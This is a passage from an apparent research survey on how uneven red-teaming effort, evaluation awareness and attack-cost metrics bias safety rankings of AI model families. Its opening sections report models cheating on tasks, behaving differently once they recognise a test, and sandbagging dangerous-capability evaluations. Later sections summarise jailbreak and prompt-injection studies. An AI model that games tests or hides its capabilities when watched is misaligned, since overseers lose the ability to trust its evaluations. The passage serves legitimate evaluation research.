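The effect can also vary greatly within a family. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The older model therefore cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line, and more than seven times as often with it. The experiment used only one task and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they illustrate how a test that is easy to recognize as a test could exaggerate an improvement.

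Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test. The company reported modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, in a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This may mean that Opus 4.6 is somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether it is being tested may help the model recognise people who are trying to misuse it, in which case the check would also help in real use.

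Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in an OpenAI safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

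The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on knowing it was a test. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, while telling them the correct or incorrect purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions.

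OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them. But the gap between test and real use differed by up to 27 points across models, enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores. The study covered only six models, and the real cases only roughly matched the test cases.

How often models recognise tests also varies by family and date. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to the US level within a few months. The same test could therefore be biased differently for a Chinese family in 2026 than it was a year earlier. Reusing a test makes this worse. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for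 the next to identify as a test.

It is difficult to correct for models recognising tests because they often don't mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly distinguish test prompts from real conversations using the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test prompts contained no sign that it had recognised a test. Some of the internal difference may reflect the prompts' format. When Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose, two models that had been fairly good at identifying tests did no better than chance.

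Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A ranking based on that evaluator's results would have to leave the model out, even though the evaluator had put effort into testing it.

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes this as one of the concerns in Anthropic's 2026 risk report. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sandbag when told to, but it had not seen any do so spontaneously by the time of its trends report.

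### Why dangerous models get more testing

If testers search suspected models more thoroughly, effort and risk will be correlated even if effort doesn't affect the score. This is reverse causation, because the risk, or the suspicion of it, causes the testing.

Developers' safety policies call for more scrutiny of models that may pose more risk. Anthropic used its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) to try out the kind of evidence it expected to need for models above a threshold called ASL-4, which concerns the ability to do AI research. Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the report was a practice run, but an internal team and METR still reviewed it. A model above the threshold would have needed this extra scrutiny because of its capabilities, so we would expect the most capable models to have the longest records of testing.

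Government testers also choose models by expected risk. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report focuses on models at the frontier of capability that people are most likely to use in high-stakes settings. The Institute tests open models "where relevant". FAR.AI suggests that governments could use its safeguards standard to direct limited testing budgets to the models that most need scrutiny. Testing effort would then depend on weak safeguards as well as capability.

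This selection can reinforce itself in capability scores. The Institute spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If testers do this only for models that already look capable, they will exaggerate those models' lead over the rest.

Choosing models by capability has less effect on rankings of how easily attackers can misuse them. In the Institute's analysis of data from an attack competition, a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes robustness mostly to the resources that developers put into defences. A wealthy developer may therefore have models that are famous enough to attract many testers and also unusually hard to break. Heavily tested models would then tend to have low risk scores, even if no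 tester's report had led to a repair.

### How the same effort can go with high or low scores

In this causal picture, a model's true risk affects how much effort testers put into testing it. Their effort affects how many failures they find, and those findings lead to repairs that lower the true risk of later versions. A model's score can also change without an equal change in its risk if the model was trained on public tests or can recognize when it is being tested.

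Suppose testers spend 100 hours on family A, 200 on B and 300 on C. They find 20% of a model's flaws in 100 hours, 40% in 200 and 60% in 300. Each family's score is the number of flaws they find in its current version.

| Situation | Flaws present in A, B, C | Flaws found in A, B, C | Correlation between effort and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are equally risky | 60, 60, 60 | 12, 24, 36 | 1.00 |
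| Testers spend more time on riskier families | 30, 60, 90 | 6, 24, 54 | 0.99 |
| Earlier testing led to some repairs in B and C | 60, 40, 20 | 12, 16, 12 | 0 |
| Earlier testing led to more repairs in B and C | 60, 25, 10 | 12, 10, 6 | −0.98 |

In every row, testing any of these models for 300 hours instead of 100 would find three times as many flaws, yet the correlation ranges from almost perfectly negative to perfectly positive. A correlation of zero therefore doesn't mean that the scores are unbiased. In the third row, A and C tie although A has three times as many flaws.

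A positive correlation doesn't prove that the order is wrong either. In the second row, C is the riskiest family, but its score is nine times A's, though it has only three times as many flaws. In the last row, the order is also correct, but A looks only twice as risky as C, though it has six times as many flaws.

### One version and a family over time

Repairs cannot affect the score of an unchanged model version, and more testing of that version can only add to the list of its known flaws. Comparing a family's current version with an earlier one shows the effect of repairs.

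Suppose version 1 has 60 flaws and testers find 36. The developer repairs all 36 but introduces 6 new flaws, so version 2 has 30. If testers find 18 of those, the current score falls from 36 to 18, in line with the risk. But the total number of flaws ever found in the family rises from 36 to 54. A ranking based on that total would penalise the family for the 36 flaws already repaired.

In practice, testers who repeat the same search on version 2 will probably find fewer than 18 flaws. The first search missed 24 of that version's 30 flaws, and the same methods may miss them again. The score would then fall by more than half, although the risk has only halved. To avoid this, testers need new methods for the second round, even if they spend the same number of hours.

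A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter without changing the model's name, so two tests a month apart under the same name may cover different systems. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies keep their flaws for as long as anyone uses them, even if the family's newest version scores well.

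## Detecting the effect of effort in a ranking

Riskier families attract more testing, and testing leads to repairs, so simply comparing effort with scores cannot show whether effort biases the ranking. Researchers could test for bias directly by recording the effort spent on each family, measuring its true risk independently, and checking whether heavily tested families score higher than their risk warrants. No published study appears to have done this.

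*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) comes closest to testing how attention relates to risk. It compares how well custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose, resist seven types of attack at different levels of popularity. The less popular ones were generally more vulnerable. Custom GPTs are apps, not model families, and popularity is only a rough stand-in for attention. The researchers also ran their own attacks instead of counting published flaws, so the result does not show whether attention inflates such counts. But if popular products really are safer, the correlation between attention and risk score could be zero or negative even where attention inflates the scores.

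Without a direct test, researchers have to rely on indirect ones, each of which can give a positive result for reasons other than effort.

### Comparing rankings at different budgets

A tester who has recorded every attempt can score all the families at one, ten and a hundred attempts per request and compare the resulting orders. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

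where n is the number of families, d is the difference between a family's two ranks, and there are no ties. With six families, ρ is 0.94 if two neighbours swap places. It is 0.14 if the first family drops to last and the other five each move up one.

A low ρ suggests that the order depends on the budget, so a ranking that mixes budgets could be wrong. To show that a particular ranking is wrong, the tester also needs to know what budget each family received.

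Chance can also produce a low ρ. Suppose one model fails on 2% of requests and another on 3%, and a test sends 250 requests to each. The safer model will do no better than the other in more than a quarter of such tests. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives no leaderboard for its four models because most of the differences were within the margin of error at 50 to 100 items per score. To see how much the order changes by chance, a tester should run the test twice at the same budget or split the requests randomly into halves. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence that the budget affects the ranking.

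Scores that are all close to 0% or all close to 100% cause the same problem, because the differences between models are then mostly noise. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) drops eight of 56 benchmarks before comparing how they rank models. Four left too little room to tell the models apart, and four failed a check for whether rankings depend on models following the required answer format.

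The choice of measure can greatly affect how safe even a single model looks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks. In areas such as hacking and influence operations, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but the search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. The model would look safe if ranked by success per attempt, but much less safe if ranked by how many scenarios had a working attack.

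Testers can apply the same check to the breadth of a search. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports that identical attacks on AI agents had an average success rate of 37.5% through the usual entry point and 46.5% through each model's weakest one. Across 13 models, the mean increase was 9.1 percentage points but the median was 1.4, so a few models account for most of the gap. Of the three models that stayed below a 20% threshold at the usual entry point, two exceeded it elsewhere. The ρ across the whole panel could easily be high despite changes like these, so testers should also check how far each family moves.

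### Retesting every family with one protocol

A tester can also check a published ranking by giving every family the same requests, attempt budget, harness and judge in a retest. This requires access to the versions that the original ranking covered. If the families that originally received the most effort look much safer relative to the others in the retest, unequal effort is a likely explanation. Dziemian and colleagues did something similar when they ran a common set of attacks after the 2026 prompt injection competition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved up from last place.

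The order can also change because developers have since repaired flaws, the new protocol suits one family better, or the two tests measure different things. The last of these can have a large effect. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of social bias, such as gender stereotypes about jobs, on the same ten frontier models. Eight tests clearly detected bias, but they ranked the models differently. The direction of the bias also depended on the format. When models had to choose between candidates, they mostly favoured women and working-class applicants, whereas their free writing followed the usual stereotypes.

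Every model took every test, so unequal effort is an unlikely cause of this disagreement. A retest is therefore most convincing if it repeats the original test and changes only how testers distribute their effort.

### The same model under two names

Comparing a model with itself removes differences in risk. Suppose a company offers one model under both a famous name and an unfamiliar one, and outside testers don't know the two are the same. If they report many more flaws under the famous name, a difference in risk can't be the reason.

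If both names receive equal effort and the reports are independent, each report is equally likely to concern either name, and 16 reports would split 13 to 3 or more unevenly by chance about 2% of the time. But reports are often not independent, because a researcher who finds one productive method may report five related flaws at once. The company may also have given the two products different filters or settings, and a judge who sees the name may mark the famous one more harshly.

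Two near-identical versions, such as a preview and a final release, are easier to find, but further training can change a model's safety considerably. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two medical models that another developer had built by training Qwen3 models further. The medical models scored 1.10 and 1.55 points lower than the originals on a safety scale from 1 to 10, where higher is safer. The tester therefore needs independent evidence, beyond a shared origin, that two versions are equally safe.

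### A familiarity check in a medical benchmark

*JMedEthicBench* is also one of the few AI safety tests with a published check for bias towards particular model families. It contains more than 50,000 Japanese conversations in which a user tries to get a model to violate medical ethics. Liu and colleagues scored the models on a sample of 2,345 three-turn conversations. Language models did much of the work of building the benchmark, and some of them belong to families it compares.

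Liu and colleagues had five models, one each from Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, answer the candidate questions, and kept only the questions that at least two of the models refused. They then had models from Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek write the conversations. Either step could have tailored the benchmark to the families involved.

To check the second step, Liu and colleagues compared each family's scores on conversations by its own model with its scores on the rest. Raw scores would have been misleading, because some models are safer overall and some conversations are harder for every model. They therefore subtracted both averages:

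residual = score − the model's average − the question's average.

For each of three families, they took 300 conversations by the family's own model and 300 by other models. A positive difference between the two average residuals would mean that the family does better on its own material.

| Family | Own conversations minus others | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −1.11 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini | −0.05 | 0.61 |
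| Qwen | −0.09 | 0.20 |

No family had an advantage, and Claude did worse on conversations generated by Claude. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude's top ranking, if anything, understates its lead. But Claude may simply be good at writing attacks that work on itself.

The limited scale could also produce such a gap without any familiarity effect. Suppose a Claude model scores 9.5 on every conversation, while the average model scores 8 on the conversations Claude wrote and 7 on the rest. The Claude model then leads by 1.5 points on Claude's conversations and by 2.5 on the others, a difference of −1. In this example, Claude's conversations are easier, but the Claude model is too close to the top of the scale to benefit.

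This method cannot detect an advantage that applies to every question, because subtracting the model's average removes it. The filtering step affected every question, so Liu and colleagues checked it separately. They compared 15 models from the five families used for filtering with Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, which come from other developers. The 15 scored about 1.1 points higher on average. Claude and GPT scored far above those three, Qwen slightly above them, and Gemini and DeepSeek below them.

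The difference was not significant when each model counted as one observation (p = 0.30). A 95% interval from resampling the models ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the data are compatible with almost no advantage or a very large one. The difference was highly significant when Liu and colleagues treated the 2,345 questions as the observations, but adding questions does not make up for having only three outside models. They acknowledge they cannot rule out a remaining effect of the filter.

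They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, which helped to filter the questions, scored lower (9.06) than Claude Opus 4.1 (9.36), which did not. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't help with the filtering either, and it scored lower than Sonnet, at about 8.0 (inferred from the three Claude models' average of 8.81). The two comparisons conflict, and the three models may differ in safety anyway.

### Discovery curves and bursts of attention

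If the score is a count of distinct failures, testers can plot the running total against the number of attempts or hours. A curve that is still rising steeply means the count is incomplete and more testing could change the family's rank. The curve may also rise because testers have learned a new method or the developer has released a new version, so each curve should cover only one version. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the count is complete, since the testers may just have run out of ideas.

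Virus researchers have used discovery curves to study which mammals carry the most viruses. In *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort*, Gibb, Albery and colleagues (2022) dated the first report of each of 6,571 pairings of a mammal species with a virus, from 1930 to 2018. In each of the eight wild mammal groups with the most known viruses, discoveries per year were steady or rising. They cite an earlier estimate that the records include only about 3% to 7% of a species' viruses.

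Gibb and colleagues then ranked the species by how many of their viruses were known in each past year and compared each ranking with the 2018 ranking. For all wild mammals, the rank correlation was 0.48 for the 1991 ranking. For bats alone, it was 0.59 for the 2010 ranking and only 0.28 for the 2001 ranking. A researcher who ranked bat species in 2001 would therefore have produced a very different order from one who ranked them in 2018.

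The change among bats came after the SARS epidemic of 2002, when funding for virus surveillance in wildlife grew and researchers searched bats especially hard. The viruses they found had presumably been there before, so most of the change in the ranking reflects the increased searching.

An AI researcher could make the same before-and-after comparison for an unchanged model version that suddenly becomes famous, for example after a widely reported incident. The researcher would need dated findings for that model and for others that stayed out of the news. If the number of flaws found in the famous model rises from four a month to twelve while the others' counts barely change, attention is the likely cause.

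The comparison models matter because new methods can raise the count of flaws for every model. Better techniques for detecting viruses, for example, arrived in the same years as the new funding for bat research. The incident may also reveal an attack that works especially well on the famous model, so testers would find more flaws for the same amount of work.

### Adjusting for recorded effort

Researchers who have a record of effort can include it in a regression. For model families, a simple version would be

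score = a + b × log(effort) + c × risk + error,

where risk is an independent measure, such as the result of a retest with one protocol. A positive b would indicate that, among equally risky families, the more heavily tested ones score higher. If the regression leaves out risk, b can be positive merely because testers choose riskier models. Errors in the risk measure can have the same effect.

Virus researchers have used publication counts to measure research effort when studying whether some animals are especially likely to carry zoonotic viruses, which can pass from animals to humans. In *Host and viral traits predict zoonotic spillover from mammals*, Olival, Hosseini and colleagues (2017) controlled for research effort when they predicted what share of each species' viruses is zoonotic. Their estimates of undiscovered zoonotic viruses were highest for bats. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis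 of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* reports these estimates as about 17 per bat species and about 10 per rodent or primate species.

Mollentze and Streicker (2020), in *Viral zoonotic risk is homogenous among taxonomic orders of mammalian and avian reservoir hosts*, reached a different conclusion. They linked each of 415 viruses to the group of animals that maintains it in nature, not to every species in which someone had detected it. The two methods can give very different results. For example, bats account for 76% of the recorded pairings of dengue virus with a host, but scientists regard nonhuman primates as the source of the outbreaks that start in animals.

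Mollentze and Streicker measured effort by the number of publications on each virus and the number of virus-related publications on each animal group. They took logarithms of these counts because they expected each further publication to matter less. Publications on the virus explained 15.2% of the deviance (a measure of variation) in whether a virus was known to infect humans. A general effect of the animal group explained less than 0.01%.

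Adjusting for effort can also hide a real difference, because scientists study a virus more once it has infected people. Mollentze and Streicker therefore repeated the analysis without the virus publication counts and still found no general effect of animal group. Risky AI models attract more study too, so AI researchers could run the regression with and without effort. If a difference between families appears in only one version, the conclusion depends on why testers chose those families.

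In the 2020 analysis, the number of species in an animal group largely explained how many zoonotic viruses it had. Bats had 22, fewer than the 28 expected from their number of species, so their high total did not make them unusually dangerous for a group of their size. Rodents had 41, compared with 42 expected. Even-toed hoofed mammals and whales together had 28, more than twice the 12 expected, perhaps because many of them are livestock living close to people.

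The animal group that looks most dangerous has changed several times. According to *Impacts of biodiversity and biodiversity loss on zoonotic diseases*, one early analysis ranked hoofed mammals and carnivores first and bats last. Other researchers soon emphasised bats, and later analyses ranked rodents at or near the top.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Global shifts in mammalian population trends reveal key predictors of virus spillover risk* still finds that bats and primates stand out after adjusting for publication counts. But *Network embedding unveils the hidden interactions in the mammalian virome* predicts fewer undiscovered viruses in some heavily sampled groups of bats and rodents, as would be expected if their high counts partly reflect sampling. *Pathogens and planetary change* (Carlson, Brookson and colleagues, 2025) notes that bats make up 22% of mammal species but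 host 35% of known mammal viruses, and calls such patterns "nearly impossible to separate from sampling effort".

Scoring every virus from its genome, without information about its host, is closer to a uniform retest. *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences* did this and found no higher risk for viruses from bats or rodents, but a higher risk for those from primates. However, the scoring model learned from known viruses, which people have studied unevenly. *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?* warns that the data behind such risk models probably represent less than 1% of vertebrate viruses.

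### How little six to ten families can show

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. In the regression for model families, the first limit on power is the precision of each family's score. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats safety evaluations like clinical trials, whose size determines what they can establish. Suppose one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%. Among the eight published test suites that Kaur examined, the smallest, with 250 prompts, would detect the difference only 15% of the time. The largest, with 2,100 prompts, would detect it 59% of the time. For 80% power, each model needs about

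(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,680 prompts,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. It takes far fewer prompts to show that a single model's failure rate is low. If 298 independent prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

Prompts that are variants of one another provide less information than independent prompts. If a benchmark has m variants of each template, and results within a template have a correlation of w, then n prompts are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (m − 1)w) independent ones. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. Kaur also argues that an expert who tries a hundred approaches, learning from each, has run one trial, not a hundred. A record of effort that counts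 each approach as a separate trial will therefore exaggerate the evidence from the expert's work.

The second limit is the number of families, and longer tests cannot remove it. To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, a simple correlation between effort and score must reach 0.81 with six families and 0.63 with ten. A non-significant result gives little information about the true correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.4 among eight families is compatible with any true value from about −0.4 to 0.9.

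Separating effort from true risk is harder still. Let r be the correlation between effort and score among equally risky families. If the regression controls for risk, its power is approximately

Φ(√(n − 4) × atanh(r) − 1.96),

where n is the number of families, atanh(r) is ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose effort is unrelated to risk and r is 0.5. Among equally risky families, effort then accounts for 0.25 of the variance in scores, and everything else accounts for 0.75. Now suppose testers concentrate on the riskier families, so that effort and risk correlate at 0.8. Only 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the variance in effort remains among equally risky families. Effort's contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.09 while the other 0.75 is unchanged, so r falls to √(0.09/0.84), or 0.33.

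| Number of families | Power if effort is unrelated to risk | Power if effort and risk have a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 7% |
| 8 | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% |
| 30 | 80% | 41% |

The approximation is rough for so few families, and it assumes that the tester can measure true risk without error. Even so, with six families and the more realistic pattern of testing, the regression would detect the bias barely more than 5% of the time, which is its false positive rate. It would need about 72 families to reach 80% power, far more than most rankings contain.

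Adding more versions of the same families helps less than it seems. Suppose a researcher tests five versions of each of ten families, effort is the same for all versions of a family, and the part of their scores that the regression doesn't explain has a correlation of 0.8 within families. The formula for related prompts gives 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), so the 50 models provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. Extra versions are much more useful if testers gave them different amounts of effort, because the researcher can then compare versions within a family and remove whatever those versions have in common.

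## Designing comparisons with equal or measured effort

With only six to ten families, testers can rarely detect the effect of unequal effort in a finished ranking. Preventing the problem is easier, either by testing every family with the same effort or by recording effort and making it part of the score.

### Equal budgets

The simplest design gives every model the same requests, number of attempts, judge and settings. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) works largely this way. Averaged over all the models and attacks, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% when the requests included a jailbreak. Scores are comparable only within an edition, so the fall in the gap between these two rates from 19.8 percentage points in the previous edition to 7.57 in this one doesn't show that models have become safer. The new edition uses different models, requests,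 attacks and judges.

Even within an edition, the same attack can draw more unsafe responses from one model and fewer from another. Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. An attacker who noticed this would use the plain requests, so ranking models by their jailbreak scores alone would make these three look safer than they are. Testers could avoid this by counting a model as failing on a request if either version gets an unsafe response.

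Giving all models the same settings can also be difficult. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, the organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning to be fair to models without it, but three of the 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran with it on. When Dziemian and colleagues later ran the common set of attacks, Kimi K2 failed on 35% of them without reasoning and 30% with it. A difference of that size could reverse the ranking of two models with similar failure rates.

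A shared pool of attacks is unfair if most of them come from testing one model family. None of the pooled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus would have a 0% attack success rate on a pool of those attacks alone. On a pool of attacks that had broken Opus, Opus would fail about half the time or more and look about as vulnerable as the other models.

Dziemian and colleagues tried to balance their pool by taking up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. But participants had found so few attacks on Opus that it supplied only 44 of the 2,679. The researchers also tested each model on the attacks found against it. Opus failed on about 67 attacks, and at least 20 or so of these were probably from its own 44. A fairer comparison would give each source model equal weight and leave out the attacks found against a model when scoring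 it. This would add noise, because the 44 attacks from Opus would count for as much as several hundred from a weaker model.

### Risk as a function of computing power

Two attacks can also make the same number of attempts but use very different amounts of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare three kinds of attack by the computation they use. They estimate that running a model once takes about 2NL arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens.

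A template attack puts the request into a stock format, so each attempt takes one run of the target and one of the judge. A rewriting attack also runs a second model to rephrase the request. A gradient attack uses the target's internal calculations to search for text that makes it comply, and runs the target more than 100 times per attempt. All three attacks broke the base version of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, on every request within ten attempts. But the gradient attack used 6.4 times as much computing power as the template attack to reach a 50% success rate.

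Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a risk-compute curve, with one point for each number of attempts k. The vertical axis shows R(k), the share of requests broken within k attempts. The horizontal axis shows C(k), the average computing power used per request when attempts on a request stop as soon as it breaks.

Suppose a tester has four requests, and each attempt uses 3 TFLOPs (trillions of floating-point operations). One request succeeds on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the fourth. The remaining one does not succeed.

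| Attempts allowed (k) | Risk R(k) | Average computing power C(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.25 |
| 3 | 50% | 6.75 |
| 4 | 75% | 8.25 |

Two summary scores come from the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(k) at which R(k) reaches 50%, or 5.25 TFLOPs here. Average efficiency is

AE = (area under the curve) / C(k_max),

where k_max is the largest number of attempts allowed. In the example, the area is 2.53 and AE is 0.31. A higher value means that the attack achieves more for a given budget. By this formula, AE is an average risk between 0 and 1. However, the published values are in risk per TFLOP, which implies a further division by computing power.

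Ehghaghi and colleagues applied these measures to ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. They allowed up to ten attempts on each of 200 requests and repeated every test ten times. One comparison was between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, original | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained | Broken within ten attempts, original | Broken within ten attempts, safety-trained |
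|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
| Rewriting | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient | Not reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

The safety-trained version is harder to break than the original with templates or rewriting but much easier to break with the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because its training used adversarial requests in natural language, whereas the gradient attack produces strange strings of text. Under the rewriting attack, the order also changed with the computing budget, with the original more robust at low budgets and less robust at higher ones. For each of the three attacks, the order of compute needed to reach 50% risk was the same on a second benchmark, although the two benchmarks share some requests.

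An attacker who can choose would use the template attack on either model, because it takes the least effort. By that standard, the safety-trained version is slightly more robust. It is also more robust when measured by the highest success rate within ten attempts, which is 98% on the original (by rewriting) and 83% on the safety-trained version (by templates). The gradient result therefore matters less for a ranking than it first appears. But scoring each model by the known attack that takes the least effort brings back the bias from unequal testing, because a tester who tries more kinds of attack on a model is more likely to find an easy one, so every family needs to be tested with the same list of attacks.

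Measuring effort by compute introduces its own bias, because larger models take more compute to run. With the gradient attack, reaching 50% risk took 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study as on the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so much of this difference would occur even if both models reached 50% risk after the same number of attempts.

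Measuring effort by computing power instead of number of attempts can change the order of families. After ten attempts, the template attack had a lower success rate on Qwen3-4B (86%) than on the final version of Tulu 3 (90%). Yet reaching a 50% success rate took less computing power on Qwen3-4B (21.2 TFLOPs) than on Tulu 3 (25.7 TFLOPs). Qwen3-4B therefore looks safer by success rate but more dangerous by computing power, probably in part because it is half the size of Tulu 3 and needs less computing power to run.

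For closed models, outsiders usually don't know the number of parameters, so they can't calculate how many operations an attack uses. Money is a more useful unit for these models because the attacker pays the provider's price per token. Ehghaghi and colleagues also count the judge's computation, although a human attacker could read the answer instead of using a judge. With the text lengths they state, their formula gives more than 30 TFLOPs for a single template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model, most of it for the judge. Some of their published totals for models of this size are below 10 TFLOPs, so the absolute figures need checking.

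### Models that do not break within the budget

The gradient attack never reached 50% risk on Qwen3-4B, and Ehghaghi and colleagues record the compute needed to reach it as infinite. It would be more accurate to record it as more than the compute they used, which statisticians call a right-censored value. Survival times are censored in the same way when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, because the researchers know only that those patients survived past the end of the trial.

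Recording censored values as infinite favours families that testers have barely examined. Suppose family A reaches 50% risk after 40 TFLOPs. If family B has not reached it after 300, B is harder to break with that attack. But if testers gave up on B after 30, they don't know which family is harder to break. B would rank first in both cases if its value were infinite. (Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version are the same size and had the same ten attempts, so their order under the gradient attack is clear.)

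Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored data, offers a way to use results from unequal budgets. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents in several languages, uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator to relate the discovery of jailbreaks to the number of attack strategies tried. The estimated share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is

S(k) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ),

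where nⱼ is the number of requests on which testers made a jth attempt, and dⱼ is the number that broke on that attempt.

Suppose testers start with ten requests, and two of them break on the second attempt. The testers then run short of money and abandon four requests after the fifth attempt. One of the remaining four breaks on the eighth attempt, and the other three are still unbroken after the tenth. The estimated share of requests still unbroken after ten attempts is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4) = 0.6, so an estimated 40% would break within ten attempts. Dividing the three broken requests by all ten would give 30%, which is too low because four of the requests never had a sixth attempt. Leaving out those four would give 50%, which is too high because they had survived five attempts.

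This estimate assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how likely an attack on a request is to succeed. It will be too high if testers abandon requests that look hopeless, and too low if a provider suspends accounts just as their attacks are getting close to success. No estimator can be used to determine what would have happened beyond the longest test.

Very rare failures are almost always censored. If a request produces an unsafe response once in a million tries, a test of ten responses will almost certainly miss it. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes predicting a lower bound on the number of responses before the first unsafe one. This bound helps developers identify which requests need stronger safety checks, but it is a poor basis for ranking models, because a model with a lower bound of 1,000 responses may be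 safer than one with a lower bound of 5,000.

### A discount for slow successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, combine success and effort in a single score. For each request, let S be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let K be the number of calls to the target after the first one, and N the most that the attack could make. The score for the request is

max(0, S − c × (K/N)²),

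and the cost-aware success rate is the average over all requests. Menon and Cheng set c at 0.2, so a success on the first call counts as 1 and a success that uses the whole budget counts as 0.8. They do not justify this value, and it can determine the order. Suppose attacks on model A succeed on 50% of requests, always on the last call, and attacks on model B succeed on 35%, always on the first. With c at 0.2, A scores 40% and looks riskier than B. With c at 0.4, A scores 30% and looks safer.

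Dividing by N also keeps the discount from measuring effort on a common scale. Menon and Cheng allowed up to 250 iterations for a gradient attack and 20 for a rewriting attack. A success that uses the full budget loses 20% in either case, although the gradient attack took more than ten times as many calls.

They tested three older open models.

| Model | Gradient attack, plain rate | Gradient attack, cost-aware rate | Rewriting attack, plain rate | Rewriting attack, cost-aware rate |
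|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

The discount did not change the order of the models under either attack. For the rewriting attack, every cost-aware rate is exactly 0.8 times the plain rate, as if each success had used the whole budget. Menon and Cheng say that this attack ran through all 20 iterations in their experiments, so the score can't be used to tell which models broke early. The choice of attack matters far more than the discount, since Vicuna is the most vulnerable of the three models under one attack and the least under the other.

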